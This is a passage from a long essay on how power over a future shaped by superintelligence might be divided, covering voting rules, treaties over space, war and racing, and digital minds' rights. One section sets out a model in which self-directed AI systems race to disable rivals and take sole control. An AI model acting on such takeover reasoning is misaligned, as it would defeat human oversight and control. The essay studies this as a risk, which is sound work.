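The AI could also add up everyone's preferences, after rescaling each person's scores so that they vary by the same amount across all possible outcomes. This gives enormous influence to someone who wants one exact outcome and considers all others equally worthless. With M possible outcomes, the rescaled gap between that person's favourite and the rest is about √M, compared with a gap of 2 for someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half. One person of the first kind can therefore outvote eight billion of the second if there are more than about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> outcomes, and there are vastly more ways than that to arrange even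 one galaxy. That person would then get their favourite outcome even if it involved torturing everyone else.

The essay argues that all these methods fail because they give people almost no say over which wishes about them the AI adopts. It proposes giving everyone such a say. For example, the AI could ignore any wish about Steve unless it is for his good or he accepts it. In one of the essay's examples, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, but everyone else would like the AI to change him so that he no longer enjoys it. The AI would change Dave if it did what the group wanted, but not if it gave him a say.

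This would protect people who are alive when the AI starts work. It would do less for victims a cruel person might create later, since they would have no say unless the rule also covered them. The AI might also have to judge what is good for Steve, since someone who believes that punishment saves souls could say they want to torture him for his own good.

### A dictator's portion of space

States may divide space before their citizens get any say. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project recommend that the United States and China monitor each other's AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. They want the deal to include all major powers, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, each country with advanced AI might end up giving its AI the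 country's own values or letting companies and individuals choose. The AI systems would then bargain over any conflicts.

Plans of this kind could give a dictator permanent rule over everyone who ever lives in their country's portion of space. If China received galaxies in proportion to its population, it would get about 3.5 billion of the 20 billion. A treaty that guaranteed each state control of its own portion would also commit states not to rescue people living in another state's portion.

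Plan A's epilogue gives shares to individuals, which would help. But a dictator who controlled a country's AI and police might force citizens to sign over their shares. People could also sell their shares. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that some people would buy up others' galaxies and that the resulting property rights would be permanent.

Whether a treaty is worth signing depends partly on what would happen without it. Suppose a dictator would get 17.5% of space under the treaty and would otherwise have some chance of winning everything. On linear values, and leaving aside the costs of a race or war, the treaty lowers the dictator's expected share only if that chance is above 17.5%. If it is 5%, the treaty more than triples the expected share. The worry is most serious when the dictatorship would probably lose. But a treaty can limit what each state does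 with its portion, and a dictator who won outright wouldn't have to accept such limits.

### Enforcing limits across galaxies

The parties would have to arrange enforcement before the first spacecraft leave. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of an atrocity and send help. If defence is easier than attack in space, that help might still fail to stop it. The essay proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, to enforce a short universal code that forbids, among other things, astronomical amounts of suffering. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony, inspect how people used their computers, and let no spacecraft leave without a copy of itself.

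Such inspections could also help people who offer a distant tyrant something in return for not torturing anyone. Without inspections, they couldn't tell whether the tyrant had kept the deal, because a computer running a paradise may look the same from far away as one running a torture chamber. They might keep their side of the deal for millions of years before learning that the tyrant had broken it.

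The nightwatchman would also be dangerous. If every copy had the same flaw, it could threaten every colony at once. Different designs would spread the risk but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of failing, a single design used everywhere has a 1% chance of failing everywhere. With 100 independent designs, each used in an equal share of colonies, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, but on average 1% of colonies are affected. If the harm from cruelty is proportional to the number of colonies affected, the expected harm is the same in both cases, just as it is whether one randomly chosen ruler holds all the power or everyone has an equal share.

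A bad code could also last forever. If it is too broad, it could prevent moral and social progress, and if it is too narrow, cruel people will find ways around it. Forethought suggests updating the code by vote, but making it easier to change would also make it easier to weaken. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It also considers having the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other, but admits that this wouldn't prevent suffering, which would require protection for as long as anyone could be cruel.

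### Bans on torture and a right to leave

Plan A's rules for space include bans on slavery and torture. One reader of the scenario thought the rules were far from sufficient or well defined, and that space would still lose much of its possible value if fanatics owned large parts of it. Another replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle between ideologies, and that mutual tolerance had worked better than most other answers to religious war. Both could be right, since a ban on torture may prevent the worst futures without ensuring that any galaxy is used well.

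Even defining torture is difficult. Plan A's supplement on space says advanced AI might need to do a lot of thinking to settle the exact limits, and it lists the nature of negative experiences among the open questions. The law could forbid obvious cases involving familiar kinds of minds and leave a wide margin for error. With new kinds of minds, though, a cruel owner might cause suffering that no inspector recognises, or an overcautious inspector might forbid something harmless.

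One of the readers also suggested a right to leave, which depends less on a definition because people can judge their own lives. But they need to know about somewhere better, want to go, and have a place that will take them. A ruler could hide the alternatives or raise people never to want them. Some people might give up the right voluntarily. Another reader expected religious believers to ask their AI systems to keep them faithful, first out of devotion and then in competition to prove their loyalty. The reader who had defended "live and let live" doubted that many beliefs would survive unchanged for long, and suggested forbidding permanent commitments by people who had no idea what they were giving up.

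These rights work best if no bargain can override them, because a cruel owner who can demand payment for respecting them can still hold the victims hostage. People would therefore have to agree on the rights before they divide the galaxies, and nobody should be able to trade those rights away afterwards.

### Who would decide which values to exclude?

A stricter remedy is to give some values no share. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 90% of people, as long as they had rights themselves, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them, even after ideal reflection. The AI's builders might then regret having given everyone a say.

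His answer is to have the AI first work out what all of humanity would want. It then works out what the project's contributors would want and lets them accept or reject humanity's result, but not change its details. If they reject it, the AI starts again from everyone alive but leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated values that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors then vote on this second result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely so that people can reconsider. Yudkowsky argues that people who think it is fine to act without regard for others can't complain when others exclude them in the same way.

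However, the test screens for disregard for others, not cruelty. It could exclude a selfish person who wants only a quiet galaxy, yet admit a zealot who sincerely consults everyone and still believes that justice requires eternal punishment. The procedure also gives whoever builds the AI a veto over humanity's future, with votes weighted by contribution. Limiting them to yes or no makes it harder to impose their own plans, but they could still block a future that most people would rightly want.

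Letting a majority decide whose values to exclude would protect people from a small group of developers, but the majority could exclude both sadists and people whose aims merely seem strange.

If cruelty is rare, most of the people excluded by even an honest and fairly accurate test would be harmless. Suppose one person in 1,000 is cruel, and the test catches 90% of cruel people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a group of 1,000, it flags about one cruel person and ten harmless ones. If the people it wrongly flags are mainly those with unusual values, the test could remove many of the rare altruists whom a broad distribution of power was meant to include. Somebody must also write and enforce a ban on torture, but harmless people with unusual values can obey it and keep their share.

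## War, races and waste among many independent powers

Some of the main arguments for putting one person or group in charge are that rivals may fight, waste resources in a race for territory, or compete so hard that none of them can act on their values without falling behind. Advanced AI could ease some of these problems and make others worse.

### Why rational rivals fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational enemies should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. Suppose they dispute territory worth 1, and war would destroy 0.1 of value for each side. Strongland can expect 0.7 from fighting and Weakville 0.1, so both would do better with any deal that gave Strongland between 0.7 and 0.9.

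Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that deals that both sides would prefer to war exist under very broad conditions, and asked what stops rational leaders from making them. His two main answers were private information and the inability to commit. He gave less weight to a third, that some stakes cannot be divided.

Private information can leave the two sides with no deal both would accept. Suppose Weakville has a secret weapon that makes the odds even. It now expects 0.4 from fighting and will concede at most 0.6, while Strongland still demands at least 0.7. Weakville could reveal the weapon, but Strongland might then find a way to counter it. Announcing the weapon without showing it wouldn't help, because a country without one would have the same reason to claim it had one.

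AI and cryptography might solve part of this problem. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that states could one day prove a fact about their forces, such as their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, without revealing details an enemy could exploit. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader was. But technology may help deception just as much. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking software that would secretly cheat in nuclear warhead inspections. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

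The inability to commit is harder to solve, and a race to build superintelligence makes it worse. Suppose Strongland will soon have superintelligence, after which Weakville would have no chance in a war. Strongland would promise Weakville 0.15 of the territory in return for peace, which is more than the 0.1 Weakville can expect from fighting today. But once Strongland has superintelligence, it could take the 0.15 back with almost no losses. Weakville may therefore attack while it still has a chance of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has superintelligence.

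Assadi describes several ways states might commit themselves to a treaty. They could deposit large sums that they would lose by breaking it, or jointly build robots to enforce it. AI systems might also read each other's code to check that a promise was sincere, though the code of a system like today's neural networks may be no easier to understand than a brain. A deposit works only if a state values it more than what it would gain by cheating, and a state about to control everything could do without the deposit. The danger is greatest during the race, when these tools are new and neither side has much reason to trust them.

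Supremacy is harder to divide than galaxies. If two states each want sole control of the only superintelligence, they can't both have it. They could avoid the destruction of a war by holding a lottery with the same odds, but the loser might fight anyway. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, so AI would remove this cause of war only if it solved that problem.

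Some wars come from mistakes. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had known they were starting a total war, and better AI advice could prevent such mistakes. Greater wealth might also make war less likely. A rich neighbour is more tempting to rob, but people who already have plenty gain less from robbery. The second effect can be larger if people value extra resources less the more they have, whereas someone with linear values wants the next galaxy as much as the first.

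None of this gives a probability of war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. But more independent powers mean more chances for a war to start. Ten powers form 45 pairs that could fight, and 1,000 form nearly half a million, although many of those pairs could do little damage.

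### How many powers would be left

A world of many independent powers might not last. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether one or several superintelligent AI systems would end up shaping the future. The AI systems in their model pursue their own goals, but states that relied on AI to attack and defend would face a similar problem of timing.

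In the simplest version, the leading system tries to disable the second before the second has built a defence. It succeeds if

attack time < lead + defence time

The lead is how much later the second system starts. A defence can be quicker to build than an attack and still come too late. For example, if an attack takes about 6 days, a defence about 3 and the lead is about 60, a single power almost certainly wins. If the attack takes about 30 days and the lead is only 15, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the lead could well be longer than the attack time, and so could the defence time. Either would be enough to produce a single winner.

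A leader that could win might still hold back because it doesn't know that it is ahead or fears punishment if the attack fails. It must also beat every rival. If each attack had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of beating ten rivals would be only 35%. The models leave out peaceful bargains because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both of Fearon's main causes of war would apply.

They tentatively prefer several powers to one, based on the earlier argument about random draws and flattening curves. They think a large population of AI systems would almost certainly include some that protect people, but accept that long wars between the systems could reverse the conclusion.

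However, if attack is much faster than defence, giving many independent powers their own advanced AI may not keep power spread out for long, because whoever moves fastest may become the sole ruler.

### Racing for unclaimed stars

Rivals can waste a great deal without fighting. In a standard economic model of a contest, each rival's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total spending. With n equal rivals, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize's value, so together they spend (n − 1)/n of it. Two rivals use up half the value of the prize, and ten use up 90%. If the rivals could agree on a division beforehand and enforce it, they would spend nothing on the contest.

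Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, studied a race of this kind between the stars. He assumed that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. Each colony gathers resources and then launches small ships, which he calls seeds, to found new colonies. The number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

G = R/(C × A)

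where R is the resources available for launching, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the trip.

If G is above 1, some colonists could leave sooner with fewer resources, or fly further with more losses, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and claim the best systems. Others can keep up only by doing the same, so the frontier speeds up until G falls to 1 and no colony has anything to spare. On average, only one of a colony's seeds then survives, however many it launches.

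Colonists at the frontier would therefore put everything into speed and survival, whatever their ancestors had wanted. Hanson calculates that a million seeds would be as effective as a trillion if the million were twice as good at surviving interstellar dust and radiation. He compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but mostly spares the thick trunks. Resources that can't support fast growth would likewise survive, and slower colonists might use them later. But any colonists who fell behind and kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations.

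The result depends on a long race among colonies that have different values and no authority over them. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the mix of personalities among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Such coordination, like dividing territory, would be easiest before the first ships leave. His 1998 model gives some reason to expect that there will be time to coordinate, because in two of the cases he analysed, colonists did best to stay at home until local growth slowed.

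An article in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and theories of international relations to argue that settling space could raise the risk of human extinction. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls the article's picture of lawless conflict largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future.

### When competition decides what survives

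Prolonged competition may destroy the things people were competing for. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a future in which people can copy their minds onto computers. To save effort, these digital minds buy specialised services for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for deciding how to live. Minds that keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and fall behind. The economy could end up rich, intelligent and extremely complex but contain no conscious beings. In a second scenario, the workers are still conscious but spend all their time on drudgery, because music, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete.

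Small differences in growth can produce this result. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 2% a year, while the other spends a little on the things it values and grows by 1.8%. After 1,000 years, the second group owns 12% of all wealth, and after 2,000 years only 2%. It may be richer than ever in absolute terms, but if its values are linear in resources, the shrinking share is a huge loss.

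Growth at these rates can't last for many thousands of years, since resources are finite. Once growth slows, a group that spends on what it values falls behind others only if they can take its territory. Assadi points out that such a group might compete as hard as everyone else at first and turn to its real aims once it was secure. This would work only if the group's values didn't change in the meantime and defence was eventually strong enough to protect it.

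Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Larger farming populations therefore tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves, so farming spread without anyone deciding that humanity should adopt it.

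He sees three ways to avoid such a future. First, a world government could ban practices that people don't want but that give a competitive advantage. Second, independent powers could agree among themselves to avoid these practices. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, made this kind of agreement when they drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them, with no outside authority to enforce the rules. Third, defence could become so strong that people could safely ignore their competitors. Distance protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in this way until others could reach them by ship.

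If competition would decide the future when all three fail, then an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three failing. If each has a 50% chance of failing, even when the others have failed, that probability is at least 12.5%, leaving aside extinction and takeover by AI. Assadi gives no figures, and he doesn't assume that such a future would be bad. Competition has produced much that people value, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most competitive way of life were also the best.

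Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a single highest authority, could control this process for long. It might tax the most ruthlessly efficient minds and subsidise those with lives worth living. If one country did this alone, it would become less productive than its rivals, and the same competition would resume between countries. He stresses, however, that a singleton could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers as well as a dictatorship. It could also allow much variety and experiment, because it could still step in later.

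### One person who can ruin everything

A large enough group may also include someone who wants to destroy what the others value. Forethought adds such *destroyers* to its model of bodhisattvas, who want the best use of distant galaxies, and rivals, who want them for something else. In the model, a single destroyer makes the future worth nothing. A destroyer might value expansion through space for its own sake and start a ruinous race. Another might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread and destroy everything in its path.

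Suppose each of N holders has a probability p of being a bodhisattva, q of being a rival and d of being a destroyer. The probability of having no destroyers is (1 − d)<sup>N</sup>. From this we subtract the probability that everyone is an easygoer, who has no use for distant galaxies, and then multiply by the bodhisattvas' expected share:

Expected value = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)<sup>N</sup> − (1 − d − p − q)<sup>N</sup>]

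The table gives the result when p and q are both 1 in 10,000.

| Power holders | d is 1 in 10,000 | d is 1 in a million | d is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | Almost 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.45 |
| 8,000,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When d is 1 in a million, expected value peaks at 0.48 with about 26,500 holders. Below that number, the chance that a new holder is a bodhisattva outweighs the risk that they are a destroyer. Above it, the group almost certainly already includes somebody who wants the distant galaxies, so new holders mostly add risk. The peak moves only from about 5,500 holders when destroyers are as common as bodhisattvas to about 50,000 when destroyers are 10,000 times rarer.

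The last row is a strong argument against giving power to everyone only if one person can ruin the whole future. Forethought considers this rather unlikely, because the other holders would probably see the danger and demand verifiable promises before letting anyone leave the solar system. If there is only a 5% chance that technology ever gives one person such power, the expected value is about 0.475 with eight billion holders, compared with 0.497 with 26,500 and 0.001 with ten. On these figures, including too many people lowers the expected value far less than including too few.

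Someone who wants to destroy the universe also needs the means to do it alone. A voter with that wish has one vote in a billion, and can do no harm with it unless the government lets people build the necessary machines. The peak at 26,500 is therefore a limit on how many people should have independent access to such technology, and is no reason to take away anyone's vote.

### Forethought's estimate of the best number

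Forethought estimates that 10,000 to a million power holders would be best. This range combines limits of about a million from its models of bodhisattvas and moral public goods with limits of about 10,000 from its models of champions and destroyers. Forethought calls the destroyer rate it uses, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, a "wild guess".

The estimate still assumes that values are linear and that holders differ as much as randomly chosen people. The essay's writer thinks the true optimum is higher, because values with diminishing returns would probably favour more holders. So would two factors the models leave out, the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of the wrong people to seize it. Members of real groups are also more alike, so a group may need more of them to provide the same range of values. The lower end of the estimate is therefore better read as a warning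 against small groups than as a target for a ruling class of 10,000.

### Does defence have to win everywhere?

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues for concentrated power. His case depends more on what wide access to AI would let the few people who want to cause destruction do than on the existence of such people. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, whereas advanced AI can invent new weapons and build better AI. If most people had an obedient AI like this, somebody would eventually try to make engineered viruses, tiny assassination drones, home-made nuclear weapons or something nobody has thought of yet. Society would then need a defence against every kind of attack, ready in time and at a bearable cost.

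Good odds of defending against each kind of weapon may not be enough. If there are ten kinds, and defence has an independent 95% chance of beating each, the chance that it beats them all is 60%. With 50 kinds, it falls to 8%. Herd adds that continuing progress would keep changing the balance between attack and defence, so a deterrent that worked for decades might fail later. He expects preventing disaster would require constant surveillance of computers and factories, and whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that wide access was meant to avoid.

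cousin_it, Herd's opponent in their debate, replied that the power needed to threaten the whole world is a moving target, because everyone else's technology advances too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, another person's AI can find the cure. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a security agency's AI can stop a cyberattack. Larger weapons, such as nuclear bombs or diverted asteroids, are easier for a powerful government to detect. cousin_it accepts that somebody might invent an unstoppable weapon, but considers the danger from unaccountable rulers much more certain.

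The odds above may overstate the attacker's advantage because they treat each kind of weapon as separate. A government that controls access to dangerous materials and the largest computers could stop many kinds at once. But Herd's argument still requires only one weapon with no defence, and cousin_it gives no reason to think such a weapon is impossible.

Both writers rely on somebody with superior force. The police and security agency in cousin_it's examples belong to a state stronger than any individual, so his reply supports wide access to AI under a government more than it supports millions of independent powers. Herd objects that a government strong enough to stop every dangerous individual could also crush any opposition. He allows that encryption and publicly verifiable AI might let many parties jointly run the surveillance, which would answer questions about security without revealing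 anything else. People could also hold power over the future without being able to end it if advanced AI helped them with almost everything but refused to help them build such weapons.

### One government with many power holders

A sole ruler could avoid the losses from war, racing and drift, but so could a world government with a billion voters. These losses are therefore an argument for having few independent powers, but not for having few power holders.

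A small group might capture a world government and gain control of the whole world. Suppose the government would produce a future worth 0.5 if it stayed accountable. If its captors were no worse than the sole ruler people would otherwise have had, the government would still be a better choice than that ruler, since capture would only lead to the sole rule people had hoped to avoid.

The choice is harder if the captor would be worse. Suppose a government would produce a future worth 0.5 if it avoided capture and −1 if it were captured. Compared with a fairly decent sole ruler, whose future would be worth 0.1, the government has the higher expected value only if its chance of capture is below about 27%. The chance would have to be below 10% if the alternative were many independent powers who would lose 30% of the 0.5 to war and waste, leaving 0.35.

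Even a small constant risk adds up. A government with a 0.1% chance of capture each century has only a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 years. Safeguards would have to get stronger with time. But some of the tools that prevent war and terrorism, such as surveillance and a monopoly on force, are the ones that someone trying to capture the government would most want. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no outside world for its people to compare it with. It could also stagnate without falling behind rivals, which might make it more stable. Even an honest world government might decay without competitors.

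Assadi suggests that coordination between independent powers may be a more promising aim than a world government. Countries have already limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer without a world government. A coalition that agreed on rules for space and dangerous weapons could avoid much of the waste, and a usurper would find it harder to capture several armies than one. But those armies could still fight each other, and the members would again need a way to trust each other's promises.

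## Animals, digital minds and others with no share of power

Animals, people not yet born and any conscious AI systems have no share of power even where it is shared most widely, and a coup or automation could put most living people in the same position. Those without power could vastly outnumber those who have it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they can multiply faster than humans, use less energy and travel more easily between stars. How well such beings live depends on how much those in power care about them and how much they would have to give up to treat them well.

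### Buying protection

Suppose power holders have equal resources, and 1% of them care about digital minds while the rest are indifferent. Treating digital minds decently would take 0.1% of each indifferent holder's resources. Without a deal, 1% of digital minds live decently. Picking one holder at random to rule alone gives the same average, since there is a 1% chance that the ruler cares and all digital minds live decently.

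The carers can do much better by paying the others. Compensating the indifferent 99% takes 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.099% of all resources. The carers own 1%, so they can buy decent treatment everywhere for about a tenth of their holdings. Forethought similarly argues that a minority who care about digital welfare could pay for large improvements if these were cheap enough. Under an indifferent sole ruler, the people who care have nothing to offer. A small group of power holders may also include no carers. Ten randomly chosen holders have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a hundred have about a 63% chance.

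The carers might have to give up more than a tenth of what they own. Each owner can hold out for more because the carers want every owner to agree, whereas someone who wants a distant galaxy can go to another seller. If the carers were willing to give up as much as 90% of their holdings, and the two sides split the gains from the deal equally, the carers would give up about half. They would also need a way to stop each other from free-riding.

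A sole ruler, however, doesn't have to care as much. The ruler could protect every digital mind with 0.1% of all resources, whereas the carers in the example have to give up a tenth of theirs. Suppose 30% of people would give up 0.1% of their resources to protect digital minds and nobody would give up more. A random ruler then has a 30% chance of protecting all digital minds, while a world where everyone owns an equal share protects 30% of them. Broad power therefore has the advantage only if some people care a great deal about digital minds.

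Humans without power are better off than digital minds in some ways, because they can speak for themselves and may have friends and relatives among the power holders. Future people have no such connections. If the people alive today divide up all the galaxies, everyone born later will depend on gifts and inheritance. MacAskill asks whether future generations and digital people should get a share of space, and whether owners should be allowed to create beings who suffer terribly, but he says he has no good answers.

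### When the purchase fails

If mistreating these beings is profitable enough, the people who care about them can't afford to pay others to stop. With 1% of all resources, these people can compensate the others for a loss of about 1% at most. If decent treatment cost the others 5% of their resources, compensating them fully would take almost five times what the people who care own.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how owners of digital workers may delete them as soon as a better edition comes out, because the new edition produces more on the same hardware. Giving up this practice could be very expensive. Suppose a company replaces its workers every month and has to keep the old ones running. After a year, it has twelve idle generations for each working one, and 92% of its computing power earns nothing. Saving a paused copy of each old worker would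 cost far less. The cost of treating digital workers decently therefore depends partly on whether switching a mind off harms it, which people may never agree on.

People who care about animals or digital minds can also be outvoted, with no way to pay the majority to agree. If a single public vote decides how everyone treats digital minds, the indifferent 99% can refuse even a sacrifice of 0.1%. They might accept if the proposal included compensation, but a majority can also block solutions that require little sacrifice. For example, in 2023 Italy banned the sale of meat grown from animal cells, which requires no slaughter. Florida and Alabama did the same in 2024, before this meat had become a serious competitor to ordinary meat.

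Paying people to stop mistreatment can also encourage more of it. If an owner gets a dollar a year for each mind he stops mistreating, and can create another for ten cents, he will create as many as the carers can pay for. In the 1990s, Christian groups bought the freedom of enslaved people in Sudan, and critics warned that the money rewarded slave raiders. Carers could avoid this by paying each owner once for a permanent ban that covers all the owner's resources. The owner would then earn nothing by creating more victims, though before the deal he could still threaten to create them.

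### Slavery under elected and unelected governments

Britain's Parliament bought protection for enslaved people in roughly this way with the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. It paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, to free some 800,000 people in the colonies. Because the Act also banned slavery there, owners couldn't enslave more people and claim payment again. The freed people received no money, and most had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Parliament was elected, but most British men and all British women could not vote.

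The United States had a much broader electorate, since nearly all white men could vote by the 1850s. Yet slavery lasted there until 1865 and ended only through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Paying owners to free the people they enslaved would have been far more expensive than in Britain. In 1860, the four million enslaved Americans had a market value of around $3 billion, more than half of a year's national output. But cost wasn't the only obstacle. Delaware had only about 1,800 enslaved people, yet Abraham Lincoln's plan to pay their owners failed to win enough support in the state's legislature.

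Unelected rulers have sometimes freed people who had no share of power. Ahmad Bey of Tunis abolished slavery in 1846, two years before France abolished it permanently. Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million Russian serfs in 1861, although many nobles objected and an assembly of serf owners would probably have refused. But earlier tsars had tightened serfdom for generations, and Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, eight years after an elected assembly had abolished it.

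These cases show how much it matters who counts as a power holder. Enslaved people were a majority in South Carolina and Mississippi in 1860, so slavery could hardly have survived a vote of all adults there. The cases are too few to show that either kind of government is better at protecting people without power.

Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. The revolt that began in Haiti in 1791 pushed France towards its first abolition, and a revolt in Jamaica in 1831 put pressure on Parliament to abolish slavery. Forethought points out that chickens can't organise or strike, though humans kill some 200 million of them a day. Digital minds may not resist either. Developers could design them never to complain, or even to enjoy their servitude, but keeping them in servitude might still be wrong.

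### Farm animals and the price of kindness

Democracies have done little to stop factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought. Dictatorships have done no better; China, for example, produces about half the world's pork, much of it on factory farms.

Voters sometimes choose to protect animals. In 2016, 78% of voters in Massachusetts supported a ban on the sale of eggs, pork and veal from very tightly confined animals, and 63% of Californians backed a similar ban in 2018. At the time, most American eggs came from caged hens, so many of those voters must have been buying them. Like the nobles who vote for a tax but wouldn't donate, these voters supported a rule for everyone that they didn't follow on their own.

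More ambitious proposals have failed. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to phase out factory farming that also covered imports. In 2024, about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms. The campaigns differed in other ways, but the results suggest that voters will pay slightly more for eggs but won't give up cheap meat or a local industry.

Animal advocates also have far too little money to buy what they can't win by voting. Worldwide, they spend a few hundred million dollars a year on helping farm animals, while annual meat sales exceed a trillion dollars. The example with digital minds works only because treating them decently costs so little. Meat grown without animals could eventually make decent treatment of animals just as cheap, if governments allow it.

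### How much people care about AI

Surveys suggest that digital minds would start with less support than animals have. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. More respondents agreed than disagreed that an AI system should have respect and legal protection if they were confident it could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Civil and political rights such as citizenship and voting were among the least popular proposals. Both groups were much less willing to protect such systems than to protect animals, and about as willing as they were to protect businesses. Public sympathy for animals has not ended factory farming, so weaker sympathy for AI is unlikely to be enough if mistreatment is profitable.

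Many people also want high confidence before giving an AI system any moral consideration. The median threshold was 67% among the public and 65% among researchers. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that a model from the research group Rethink Priorities gives around an 8% chance that AI systems from 2024 were conscious. A person who wants 67% confidence would give these systems no consideration. But if protection takes only 0.1% of resources, it may be worthwhile at much lower odds.

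People are more willing to protect AI systems than to empower them. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found that 59% of Americans supported welfare standards for sentient AI and 37% supported legal rights. Earlier surveys cited in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* found only minority support for robot rights in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand, so reluctance to grant such rights isn't limited to democracies.

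Even people who support protection may not consider it urgent. The newsletter describes a Clearer Thinking survey of 403 Americans in which AI suffering ranked last among 16 concerns about AI. But some polls may understate concern. The Sentience Institute found that users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, expressed less moral concern for AI than a nationally representative sample.

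Idaho and Utah have already barred courts from recognising animals or AI systems as legal persons, and Tennessee has excluded AI from its definition of a person, according to the newsletter. In interviews with 29 experts on the governance of digital minds, all 27 who were asked about such state bans had concerns. One concern was that the bans could prevent mutually beneficial trade between humans and AI. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, by contrast, wants a new kind of company, run by AI agents, that would count as a legal person. AI agents could then gain economic power for commercial reasons before anyone had settled whether they can suffer.

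### Votes for minds that can be copied

Giving digital minds a share of power would make them less dependent on human sympathy, but equal votes could leave humans without influence. If a million digital minds got the vote and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber humans after 13 months. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, they could then control taxes, welfare payments and the system of property rights.

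Equal welfare payments cause a similar problem. If each digital mind has the same claim to a basic income as each human, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy one human needs for a month can support ten digital minds for a year. A government trying to support as much life as possible would then support 120 times as much by giving the energy to digital minds.

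*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the original paper for conflating two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. Each one might benefit more from resources than any human could, or there might be very many of them. Only their number matters for voting, because a mind capable of a thousand times as much joy still has one vote.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Governments could also limit reproduction, or require parents to deposit enough money to support their offspring. Shulman and Bostrom judge whether such rules are fair by asking whether we would accept the same rules for humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, most societies would surely restrict the practice.

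If copies of a digital mind share their original's vote, they can't take over by multiplying, but they may have almost no power. A trillion digital minds descended from 1,000 originals would have 1,000 votes between them, against eight billion for humans. They would again depend on people who care about them. Owners might also control how their digital minds vote. The original US Constitution gave slave states more power by counting three-fifths of their enslaved population when allocating seats in Congress, even though enslaved people could not vote.

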